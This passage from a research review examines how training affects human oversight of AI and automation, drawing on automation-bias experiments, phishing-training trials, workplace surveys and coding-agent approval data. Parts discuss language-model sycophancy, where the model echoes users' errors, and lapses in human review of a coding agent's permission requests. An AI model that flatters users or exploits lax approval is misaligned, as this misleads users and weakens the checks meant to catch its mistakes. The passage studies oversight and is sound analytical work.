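Vigilance also takes effort. While the aid was silent, students who had practised with failures requested about 19 readings a minute, roughly a third more than the 14 requested by the others, even though there was almost never a fault during these periods. Bahner and colleagues do not report how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so the training could have had other drawbacks.

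*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research on such errors, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that simple practice does not overcome complacency, or too little monitoring. It also reports that experts are affected as well as novices. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated, since two of the students who had practised still overlooked the first fault and most followed the wrong diagnosis. But a fall from 80% to 18.2% would make a large difference to an organisation's residual risk. Simple practice also differs from practice with failures, because someone who works for a month with an aid that never fails mostly practises agreeing with it.

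### Why experience on the job can mislead

Even if a single failure can teach so much, leaving the training to everyday work seems risky when nobody points out the failures. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments about a fictitious disease and an unproven drug, and analysed the decisions of 223 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 patients, half of whom an AI system had labelled highly sensitive to the drug and half less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

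The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well for both kinds of patient in the first experiment and had no effect in the second.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 105 | 118 |
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Patients treated: "highly sensitive" | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| Patients treated: "less sensitive" | 55.7% | 36.8% |
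| Doctors' rating of the drug (0–100): "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating of the drug (0–100): "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both kinds | 50 | 0 |

After 60 patients, the doctors still believed the drug worked better for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked.

Part of the explanation is that their own decisions shaped the evidence they saw. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, a doctor would see about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recover but only 14 of the other 30, because she had given the drug to fewer of them. This difference would make the label look right. To discover that it was wrong, she had to compare only the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at about the same rate (70%). In the second experiment, she had to compare treated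 patients with untreated ones, but doctors left an average of only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

Something similar could happen at the insurer. Suppose the assistant marks some recommendations as uncertain, and handlers check those closely and skim the rest. They will find most errors among the marked recommendations, because that is where they look. After a year they will feel sure that the others are safe, whether or not they are. Specialists who rework a random sample of claims would not have this problem.

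Vinas and colleagues note limits on how far the result applies. The doctors had no prior knowledge of the disease, no patient histories, and no information on whether anyone had validated the AI system. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a good reason not to, so some deference was sensible. This justifies their early decisions better than their final ratings, which they gave after seeing all the outcomes. The researchers also relied on self-report and the recruitment platform's filter to establish that participants were doctors.

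The experiments show that people can keep a wrong belief after seeing many outcomes, when each outcome depends partly on luck and also on what the person did. They do not show that feedback fails in general, because they tested no training and had no group that saw the patients without labels. The spacecraft students had much clearer feedback, because somebody told them whether they had recorded a fault or overlooked it.

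### Practice in questioning a chatbot

The older experiments used aids that raised alarms or gave short instructions. A chatbot's answer also depends on what the user types, so someone checking it has to consider the question as well as the answer. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop on this at a French middle school. Unlike Qazi and colleagues, they had an untrained comparison group.

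The workshop began with how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong or incomplete. Small groups of pupils then received a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, pupils aged about 13 to 15 worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and nobody told the pupils that three of the six prompts left out important information.

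| | Comparison group (40 pupils) | Workshop group (76 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted incomplete prompts | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted complete prompts | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Sensitivity to incomplete prompts (d′) | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.29 | 11.38 |

The largest change was in follow-up questions. Among pupils who had accepted an incomplete prompt, those who had attended the workshop were about twice as likely to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. This figure excludes pupils who rejected the prompt. More of the workshop pupils rejected it, so the remaining pupils in the two groups may not be fully comparable.

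It is less clear whether the workshop made pupils more discerning about prompts. They rejected more prompts, both complete and incomplete. The increase was larger for incomplete prompts, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant, and neither was the rise in d′. However, the workshop pupils did better when they replaced a prompt. In the comparison group, pupils who rewrote a complete prompt scored 4.29 points lower on those problems than on problems where they accepted the complete prompt, which suggests that they often discarded information they needed. Workshop pupils who rewrote a complete prompt did not show this drop in score.

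Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the input-quality half of data-entry discipline. An intake clerk who notices a missing loss date is doing much the same thing as a pupil who notices that a prompt leaves out half the problem. The clerk also needs to know what to enter, or her correction may make the input worse.

The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability, which Clerc and colleagues did not measure. The researchers also excluded 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If weaker or less motivated pupils were more likely to be absent, the workshop would look more effective than it was. The gain of about one point out of 20 is small enough that either problem could explain it, but they are less likely to explain the doubling of follow-up questions.

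The workshop seems to have helped more than the text Puppart and Aru gave their Estonian students, who became more suspicious but no more discerning. The French pupils practised for much of two hours, while the Estonian students read for four minutes. The pupils' ages, the tasks and the measures also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) studied how a user's mistakes can lead to errors in a model's advice through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in survival scenarios, first alone and then in conversation with GPT-4o. People with more wrong items in their first ranking got more wrong items in the model's advice. When the advice repeated more of a person's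 own mistakes, their final ranking tended to be worse.

All participants watched a short video on AI literacy and sycophancy between the second and third tasks. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other learned five techniques against sycophancy, such as leaving personal assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of prompting lesson, with no untrained group.

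After the lesson on sycophancy, the model was less likely to put a person's wrong items in the same positions as that person had, with odds about a quarter of those in the other group. But the model repeated just as many of the wrong items overall, and the final rankings were no more accurate. Part of the improvement may be regression to the mean. The model copied the rankings of the group that learned the techniques more closely at the start, and unusually high values tend to fall on a second measurement.

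Learning to change how the model answered did not give the participants a way to tell whether the answer was right. A claims handler could have the same problem if she asked the assistant whether it agrees that a denial is correct. A better prompt might make the reply less flattering, but she would still need to check it against the policy wording.

### Practice, feedback and specific errors

In the lessons that changed what people did, participants worked through cases instead of only reading or listening, and received feedback on how they had done. The cases contained the kind of failure they would meet later. Warnings and instructions to be sceptical had none of these features and had modest effects at most.

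The case for using specific errors is the strongest of the three because several kinds of evidence support it. Students who practised with missed alarms got better at noticing missed alarms, and people who practised with wrong diagnoses got better at checking diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people detect more errors and rely on the system more appropriately, across three kinds of task. The lessons on failure patterns by Mozannar and by Stringham produced clear gains on some tasks but no gains, or losses, on others. Specific lessons therefore seem more promising than general ones, but an employer should test a particular lesson before assuming it works.

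It is harder to tell which part of practice helps. In the spacecraft experiment, everyone received the warning but only one group practised with failures, so the difference between the groups on the first missed fault must come from that practice. But the practice included seeing the aid fail, recording the fault and hearing the result. A trainer might save time by presenting ten wrong denials to handlers in a slide show, but these experiments don't show whether this would work as well as having handlers find the errors themselves.

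The evidence on feedback is mostly indirect, because none of the experiments gave two groups the same practice and told only one of them how well it had done. The doctors who went on believing the false labels show that seeing outcomes is sometimes not enough. It is reasonable to think that an explanation would have helped them, but nobody tested this. A researcher could do so by dividing staff into four groups that either find wrong recommendations themselves or are just shown them, and that either get an explanation after each case or do not.

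The size of the benefit in real work is even less certain. Participants in the training experiments were mostly students and volunteers who were new to the task. They took the test on the day of the training or two days later, so the results are weak evidence of whether a lesson would last until the next annual course. Errors were also far more common than in most workplaces. The doctors in Pakistan received wrong advice in half of their cases, and the tissue-sample AI was wrong about one sample in six. The insurer's handlers see one wrong denial in every hundred recommendations, and people tend to stop checking after long runs of correct advice.

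Employers can be fairly confident that a warning, or a general course without practice on real errors, is a weak basis for human oversight. They have reasonable grounds to prefer training in which staff practise on the system's own failures, both silent failures and wrong recommendations, and get an explanation after each case. They do not yet have an experiment that compares experienced staff with and without such practice as they check a language model's output in their ordinary work.

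## Field trials of workplace training

Researchers have tested phishing training on tens of thousands of employees as they did their normal jobs. The training teaches staff to recognise emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or typing a password into a fake website. Filters stop many of these emails, but employers rely on staff to notice the rest, so this is a people-dependent control. Trials on this scale are much rarer for AI controls.

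Employers usually run phishing training through simulated attacks. They send staff a fake phishing email, record who clicks the link, and immediately show those people a training page. This is similar to planting errors in a claims handler's work and explaining each one she misses.

### A trial with 19,789 hospital employees

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. In 2023, the security team sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. An employee failed by clicking the link.

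The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups of about 3,950. People in the comparison group who clicked saw only an ordinary error page. In the other four groups, they saw one of these:

- a page of general tips;
- a question-and-answer exercise on a sample email;
- a page that marked the warning signs in the email they had just clicked on;
- a question-and-answer exercise about that same email.

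Averaged over the ten emails, the failure rate was 13.8% in the comparison group and 12.0% in the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. With so many employees, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The format made little difference, as the averages for the four trained groups ranged from 11.9% to 12.2%.

The choice of email had a much larger effect. A notice that the recipient's Outlook account needed a reset drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while an email about a change to the vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had failed at least once, including hundreds who failed that month after avoiding all seven earlier emails.

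Every employee also had to take an annual online security course, with videos and quizzes that covered phishing. Because the course was compulsory, there was no untrained group, so Ho and colleagues compared employees by how recently they had finished it. They found no significant difference. Someone who had completed the course in the past month was about as likely to click a phishing link as someone who was overdue to repeat it.

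Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the course gave little protection, because in other studies the benefits of training faded within months. However, the results would look the same if the course had a benefit that lasted the whole year. Such a lasting benefit seems unlikely, but only a comparison with untrained staff could rule it out.

### Few people finished the lesson

The training pages had a small effect partly because few people saw them. Only staff who clicked on an email got a page, and about 10% of recipients clicked on a typical email. The average of 1.7 points includes people in the trained groups who never received any training, so the effect on those who saw a page was probably larger.

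Staff closed the training page within ten seconds in more than half of the sessions, and they completed only 24% of sessions. The completion rate was 23% for first sessions and 24% for later ones, so staff do not seem to have grown tired of repeated lessons. By contrast, volunteers in one of the earlier laboratory studies spent 15 minutes on the material, which may help explain why such studies often report larger benefits.

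People who had finished at least one interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than people who had received an interactive exercise but never finished one. Ho and colleagues sometimes describe this as a 19% reduction in the failure rate, but the rate falls slightly less than the odds. If 30% of people would otherwise fail on a given email, 19% lower odds means a failure rate of about 26%.

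The exercise may not have caused the better results, because conscientious people are probably more likely both to finish it and to read their email carefully. Ho and colleagues argue against this explanation by pointing out that people who finished a page of tips did no better than those who abandoned one. But the interactive exercises were harder to finish, since staff had to answer every question to reach the final button, so those who finished may have been unusually careful.

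### Lessons and reminders

An earlier trial had a more discouraging result. Lain, Kostiainen and Capkun (2022), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed more than 14,000 employees of a large company for 15 months and sent them eight simulated phishing emails. Half of the employees were due to see a voluntary training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half. They also did something dangerous, such as submitting a password, 2,730 times, compared with 2,155 times for the other half.

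The training page may have given people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought that security software had just stopped a real attack. A claims handler could draw a similar conclusion if she learned that a wrong denial she had approved was only a test. The trainer should tell her that no one else would have caught a real one.

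In the same trial, short warnings at the top of suspicious emails worked much better. According to *Phishing in Organizations*, employees who saw these warnings clicked 1,427 times, compared with 3,964 for those who saw none. A longer warning that listed the reasons for suspicion did not help significantly more. The company put the warnings only on its simulated emails, though, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

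In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) then tested which part of the training works. They sent three simulated emails to 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. Some employees who submitted their details to the fake website saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The table covers people who failed at least once.

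| What followed a failure | Fell for two emails | Fell for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Follow-up email | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The follow-up email did at least as well as the training page, although it contained no advice on how to recognise phishing. Lain and colleagues conclude that training helps mainly by reminding people of the threat. In interviews, even employees who had failed repeatedly said the lesson had taught them nothing new. But the follow-up email was also mildly threatening, and some people may have become more careful because their manager had seen it. Each row in the table covers only about 130 to 150 people, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from the lesson itself.

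Lain and colleagues also tested several changes an employer might consider. Requiring people to take the training after a second failure brought no significant improvement. Showing the training page the next morning worked about as well as showing it immediately. Offering a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email did not help.

These results suggest that people who know the warning signs can still fall for phishing when they are not looking for them. At the insurer, a reminder might be enough for a handler who knows how to check an exclusion but has stopped opening the policy, while one who has never learned which exclusions the assistant misapplies needs the lesson.

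### How long the knowledge lasts

Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, measured how long the effects of a more thorough course lasted. A German state surveying office required its staff to attend a three-to-four-hour tutorial on general security, phishing and passwords. For the study, 409 employees judged which emails were phishing from screenshots.

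The surveying office's employees did significantly better immediately after the course and four months later than they had before it, but not after six months. Some benefit may have remained at six months but been too small to be statistically significant. The researchers then tried four kinds of reminder. A year after the course, employees who had received a video or interactive examples were still doing significantly better than before it. The results suggest that a yearly course leaves long gaps, and the office decided to send reminders every six months.

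At the hospital, staff were no less likely to click on phishing emails in the first month after their annual course. The courses were different, but so were the tests. People judging screenshots know that some are phishing, whereas a nurse reading email between patients is thinking about something else.

### A study in which failures halved

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, reached a much more positive conclusion. They studied more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies in one European group. The companies sent over 13,000 simulated phishing emails during 2024, and anyone who failed had to complete a short course before resuming normal work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the training began, to an average of 4.2% in the last three months of the year.

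The companies trained everyone who failed, so there was no comparison group. The improvement is measured against a single month, and other things changed during the year. The 31 emails varied in difficulty, with failure rates from 0% to 36%. Two with low failure rates, which offered Black Friday deals (1.6%) and a holiday gift (2.3%), presumably went out near the end of the year. In the hospital trial, sending the vacation email first and the Outlook email last would have lowered the failure rate from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

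Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who failed once never failed again, and they describe these employees as 70% less likely to repeat the mistake. That is a different claim, which requires a comparison with people who failed and got no training. If nobody learned anything and everyone had the same 5.1% chance of failing each of ten emails, the study's average failure rate, about 41% of employees would fail at least once. Of those, 78% would fail only once, so the 70% figure is not evidence of learning.

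The training may still have helped. It was compulsory, whereas hospital staff could close their training pages after a few seconds. New employees also accounted for about a quarter of the failures, though they made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods. But this could also be because they were less familiar with what a normal company email looks like. The study is compatible with compulsory training having a large benefit, a small one or none, so it contradicts the controlled trials less than the headline figures appear to.

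### The problem with training only those who fail

Companies that train only the people who click also have trouble evaluating the results. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 19,341 employees of an American research university, who received 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a training page. They clicked on the next email 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not clicked.

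The doubled risk probably arose because many of the people who clicked were already more likely to click than their colleagues, not because of the training page. Comparing each person only with their own average, to correct for this, produced the opposite error and made a click appear to lower the chance of the next one by 8.8 percentage points. Each employee received only about ten emails, so a single click noticeably raises that person's average and makes the rest of their record look better by comparison.

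Hydari and colleagues corrected for each person's history of clicks and reports, and for lasting differences between people. They estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They attribute 85–90% of the raw pattern to lasting differences between people, which holds at the lower figure, but at the higher figure the corrections remove only about 40% of it. Because everyone who clicked saw a training page, neither figure shows that the page did harm.

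The insurer would face the same problem if it coached only the handlers who did badly on seeded errors. Suppose every handler catches 70% of errors in the long run, and each gets five seeded errors a month. In any month, about one handler in six will catch two or fewer through bad luck, and these handlers will average 36%. If the insurer coaches them, their average will probably return to about 70% the following month, even if the coaching is useless. To find out whether the coaching works, the insurer would have to choose at random which low scorers to coach first.

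Hydari and colleagues also compared training page designs. When the page had none of the features they studied, a click raised the chance of the next click by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points when the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, and 0.1 points when it also urged people to report suspicious emails. Marking the warning signs on a copy of the email was associated with a slightly larger increase.

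Redesigning a course around these figures would be premature. The university did not assign the pages at random, and it used the pages about emotions and shortcuts only after emails that played on curiosity, so the type of email could explain part of the difference. In the hospital trial, which did assign pages at random, marking the warning signs made little difference.

The link between clicking one email and clicking the next was also stronger when the two used similar tactics, rising from 4.1 points when they had none in common to 11.1 points when they used the same ones. People may therefore have particular weaknesses, such as responding to anything that looks urgent. If claims handlers are similar, one who misses a misapplied exclusion needs more practice on exclusions rather than a general refresher, much of which would cover errors she already catches.

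### Training staff to treat AI as a partner

One field experiment tested AI training on office staff, but it measured the quality of their work. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran it with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. during a one-day training event and reported it in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*. The researchers all work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant the employees used.

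Half of the employees had ordinary training on Copilot's features. The other half learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", for example by thinking of it as a smart intern and refining its answers through conversation. Each employee then wrote a response to three concerns about AI at the company, and another AI model graded the response out of 20.

| | Ordinary training | Partner training |
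|---|---|---|
| Employees assigned | 194 | 194 |
| Documents submitted | 123 | 87 |
| Average score | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Perfect scores | 76 (61.8% of documents) | 67 (77.0% of documents) |

The difference in average scores, the main planned comparison, was not statistically significant. The difference in perfect scores was significant, but the researchers chose that measure after seeing that 68% of all the documents had full marks. They had not preregistered their analysis plan.

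Many employees also never submitted a document, especially in the partner group. Of everyone assigned to each kind of training, 34.5% of the partner group and 39.2% of the ordinary group produced a document with a perfect score, so the partner group's advantage disappears. The schedule may explain some of the missing documents. The partner group worked in the afternoon, just after a frustrating exercise in pairs in which many could not connect with their partner or did not follow the required procedure. The ordinary group had worked in the morning under looser rules.

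The experiment does not show whether either kind of training helps people catch errors, because the researchers did not plant any. An employee could get a perfect score by accepting a good draft from Copilot without checking it. Partner training might lead people to question the AI's answers, or to trust them as they would a colleague's. A researcher could find out by repeating the experiment with a few false statements in the drafts.

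### What carries over to checking AI output

The most useful lesson for AI training is that employers cannot assume staff will use the training material. If the insurer emails its handlers a link to a lesson on misapplied exclusions, many will probably close it within seconds. Setting aside working time for practice would be better, although compulsory phishing training shows that making people attend does not guarantee improvement. Differences in the difficulty of test cases can also hide the effect of training, so trained and untrained handlers should get the same seeded errors.

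Reviewing is the main task for the insurer's handlers, whereas reading email is a small part of most jobs and hospital staff received only one simulated phishing attack a month. The handlers should therefore be less likely to forget that they are supposed to be checking. Their difficulty is staying alert through long runs of correct recommendations, and the phishing trials provide little evidence on how to help with that.

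Attackers also adapt to training, for example by correcting their spelling once employees learn to look for spelling mistakes. Nobody designs the assistant's errors to get past the handlers, so a lesson about handwritten forms should remain useful until the model or the forms change. This is a reason to expect more from training on an AI system's known errors than from training on phishing, although a fluent explanation can make a wrong recommendation as convincing as a phishing email.

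A small improvement is also worth more in claims handling than in phishing. An attacker may need only one password, so a hospital with thousands of employees is not much safer when 12.0% of them click instead of 13.8%. At the insurer, each error a handler catches can spare a customer a wrong decision. If training reduced the 200 errors that handlers miss each month by the same proportion, they would catch about 25 more. About 175 would still get through, far more than the 40 in the treatment plan.

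False alarms also matter more in claims handling than in phishing reporting. In the 2022 trial, employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. About half were harmless and another third were spam or newsletters, but the company could tolerate this because software sorted most of the reports. In claims handling, a false alarm can lead an employee to overturn a correct recommendation and make a bad decision on a claim. Trainers who encourage people to report anything doubtful, as in phishing training, would therefore need to provide a second check.

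The phishing evidence is probably a better guide to the part of data-entry discipline that concerns confidentiality. Typing a customer's diagnosis into a chatbot, like typing a password into a fake website, is an occasional slip by someone who is busy with something else and often knows the rule. An employer whose only protection is a yearly course on confidential data should expect such slips to continue.

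## What surveys and usage records show

Controlled trials cover only a few workplaces. Employers have to rely on surveys and AI products' usage records to learn how common AI training is and how people use AI when no researcher has planted an error. Surveys reach many more people than trials, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Usage records show what people clicked, but rarely whether that was the right choice.

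### How many workers have had training

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries, about 32,000 of them employees. The University of Melbourne ran the survey online between November 2024 and January 2025, partly funded by the consulting firm KPMG. The sample matched the population on age, gender and region in most countries.

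Overall, 39% of respondents had received some AI training, with 50% in emerging economies and 32% in advanced ones. The trade publication HR Grapevine (2025) reports a figure of 47% for workers and describes this as "formal AI training". The survey used a much looser definition that included university courses, training at work, and "formal or informal training" outside work, so a computer science degree and a video watched at home could both qualify. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how many people have practised checking the system they use.

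The 47% figure covers all employees, so it also doesn't show what share of AI users have had training. The survey found that 58% of employees used AI at work at least every few months. If all the trained employees were among them, 81% of these users would have had training (47 ÷ 58). If trained and untrained employees were equally likely to use AI, the share would be 47%. Trained employees were more likely to use it, so the true share is probably between the two.

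Among employees whose organisations use AI, about half in advanced economies and about 70% in emerging ones agreed at least "somewhat" that their employer provided training in responsible use. These answers are almost two years old, so coverage may have changed.

### What workers say they do

Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, including 24% who had done so rarely and 42% who had done so at least sometimes. Someone who checked 499 answers and relied on one without checking would count toward the 66%, so the figure doesn't show that two-thirds of these workers usually skip checking. The survey also asked five questions about careful use, such as how often people verified the accuracy of output before using it. On average, about half answered "most of the time" or "always".

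People may not answer such questions accurately. Gillespie and colleagues warn that respondents may have under-reported bad behaviour to look better, even though the survey was anonymous. Their managers may know even less about how they use AI, since 57% said they had hidden their use of it or presented its work as their own. Some 56% said they had made mistakes at work because of AI, but people can only report the mistakes they noticed.

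Surveys are better at measuring awareness. Only two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five did not know. More than half (56%) had used AI tools at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. An employer with a written policy can ask its staff the same questions to find out whether they know about it.

### Company data in public tools

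Of the employees who used AI, 48% said they had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public AI tool. Free public tools were more common at work (70%) than tools the employer provided (42%). A privacy setting on the company's account does not protect data that employees enter elsewhere.

The 48% is a share of people, which can be very different from the share of prompts. If every prompt had a one-in-1,000 chance of containing company information, 48% of people would have entered some at least once after about 650 prompts. Similarly, a claims handler whose slip rate was exactly at the insurer's limit of 0.1% for claims with medical records would have a 48% chance of at least one slip within about 650 such claims, or a little over three months' work. The survey figure could therefore reflect habitual careless sharing or rare slips by people who use AI a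 lot. However, 34% said they had done it at least sometimes, which suggests that for many it was more than a single slip.

To interpret a published figure on leaked data, a reader needs to know whether it counts prompts, people or companies, and who decided what was "sensitive". A company that sells software to block leaks has an interest in a broad definition, which can raise the total by counting a customer's name in a routine email as a leak.

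In the same survey, employees were more likely to report breaking policy or uploading company or copyrighted material if their employer had banned generative AI (67%) or had a policy on it (56%) than if there was no policy (33%). Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective, but these figures can't establish that. Employees can't break a policy that doesn't exist, and an employer may have introduced a ban because staff were already sharing data.

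The percentages also cover only people who use AI at work, so a company with a higher percentage can have fewer people uploading data. For example, two companies might each have 100 employees. At the one that bans AI, 12 people use it anyway and eight of them (67%) upload company data. At the other, which has no policy, 60 people use AI and 20 of them (33%) upload company data.

### Some people always check and others never do

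Researchers can avoid some of the problems with surveys by recording what people do. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 online participants six factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Eighty-two people (41%) consulted a source other than AI on all six questions, 63 (32%) never did, and only 54 (27%) did on some. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to check. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so what happened during the task may have affected it. How much people said they knew about chatbots did not predict whether they checked.

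Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They looked at non-AI sources more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but they were poor judges of which questions were hard for it. When the chatbot was right, participants who thought the question was too hard for it were more likely to reject its answer.

Checking did not help much either, as people who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish trying to verify an answer from succeeding, and this experiment's design made success difficult. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and gave the chatbot the most common misleading answer from the search results. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The correct answer was a tigress from Champawat, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles*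 mosquito, which is a whole group of species. A quick search could easily seem to confirm that answer.

Claims handlers have a better source, because the policy wording settles most disputes about an exclusion. Still, some may always open the policy while the rest never do. If the insurer's log shows that handlers open the policy for 50% of denials, the insurer should check each handler's rate before booking a refresher for everyone, because those who always open it don't need the reminder.

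### What approval rates leave out

A coding agent, which carries out the steps of a programming task itself, may ask the user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading, but it had an interest in showing that human review works badly, because it was presenting a feature that replaces most of the requests with an automated check.

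An approval rate of 97% could come from excellent oversight or from none. Using the hit rate H and false alarm rate F from signal detection theory:

share refused = (share that deserve refusal × H) + (share that are sound × F)

The table shows four invented reviewers who each refuse 30 of 1,000 requests.

| Reviewer | Requests that deserved refusal | Of those, refused | Sound requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
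| Makes no mistakes | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 |
| Overlooks most dangers | 200 | 30 | 0 |
| Catches the only danger but is overcautious | 1 | 1 | 29 |

All four have the same approval rate, so telling them apart requires knowing which requests should have been refused. Another of Anthropic's figures has the same problem. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work, which Anthropic treats as evidence that they look at plans more closely. That may be true, but a developer can also reject a safe plan because she prefers a different approach.

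The 97% figure also excludes anything users have stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code have written rules that approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules are broad enough to let almost anything run.

Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and knowing this may have made them more careful. But they were working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than a developer working on her own project.

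Testers refused clearly dangerous commands about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests. The later rate is only slightly higher than the 3% at which ordinary users refuse requests of any kind. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but the later figure may also include more people who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth request sooner. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so their ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones is unknown. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is much stronger evidence of weak oversight than ordinary users' approval rate of 97%.

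People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. The Decoder describes Anthropic data in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it about 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes both changes to users watching for trouble and intervening when they see it, instead of approving each step.

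This could be a sensible way to work. It could also mean that experienced users take on harder tasks, where more goes wrong. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have been more willing to let it run from the start. Like the approval rate, the interruption rate does not show how many steps needed interrupting or whether users stopped the right ones.

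Close supervision can also be tiring. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers and found that those who considered monitoring and interruptions more demanding were more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. The demands may have tired them, or people who understand less of the code may find it harder to monitor. An employer that responds to poor reviews by requiring more approvals could make either problem worse.

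### Why trained staff can look better, or worse

The Melbourne survey compares employees who have had AI training with those who have not:

| | AI training | No AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Usually or always engage critically with AI | 53% | 40% |
| Have used AI in complacent or inappropriate ways | 63% | 46% |
| Say AI has made work more efficient | 76% | 56% |

Neither of the first two rows shows what training did, though the first could be quoted in favour of training and the second against it. The differences remained after Gillespie and colleagues accounted for how often people used AI, but training was associated with only about 3% of the variation between people on each measure. The researchers state that their analyses do not establish causes. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on AI at work and in education* is less cautious. It says that a lack of training, guidance and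 governance "appears to be fuelling" complacent use, although the trained employees in the survey reported more complacent use than the untrained ones.

Training could have made people overconfident, but it could also have helped them recognise misuse. When a survey asks about misuse, an employee who has learned that a customer's claim history is restricted will remember pasting it into a chatbot and answer "yes", while a colleague who did the same thing but never learned the rule may answer "no". Training would then make behaviour look worse in the survey even if it had improved.

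Job type alone can produce a gap between trained and untrained staff. Suppose an insurance group has 100 specialists, who catch 80% of wrong denials, and 100 general handlers, who catch 50%. Sixty specialists and 20 general handlers attend a voluntary course that teaches nothing useful.

| | Specialists | General handlers | Average catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 60 | 20 | 72.5% |
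| Did not take it | 40 | 80 | 60.0% |

The trained staff catch 12.5 percentage points more errors, although nobody learned anything. The Melbourne survey found a difference in critical engagement of about the same size.

The insurance group could control for job type by comparing specialists only with specialists. Motivation could still bias the results, because a handler who volunteers for a course on checking may already always check. Employer policy can also bias surveys that cover many companies. A company that pays for training may also provide an approved tool, a clear rule on customer data and enough time for reviews, any of which could improve behaviour. If managers send people on a course after a serious mistake, the bias would instead make training look less effective than it is.

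Statistical adjustment helps only with recorded differences, and few employers record how conscientious their staff are. If more people volunteer than the course has room for, the group can draw lots among them, so that those who get a place are, on average, no more motivated than those who don't. The result would apply only to volunteers, however, and the handlers who never open the policy wording may not volunteer.

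## Incidents in which a human control failed

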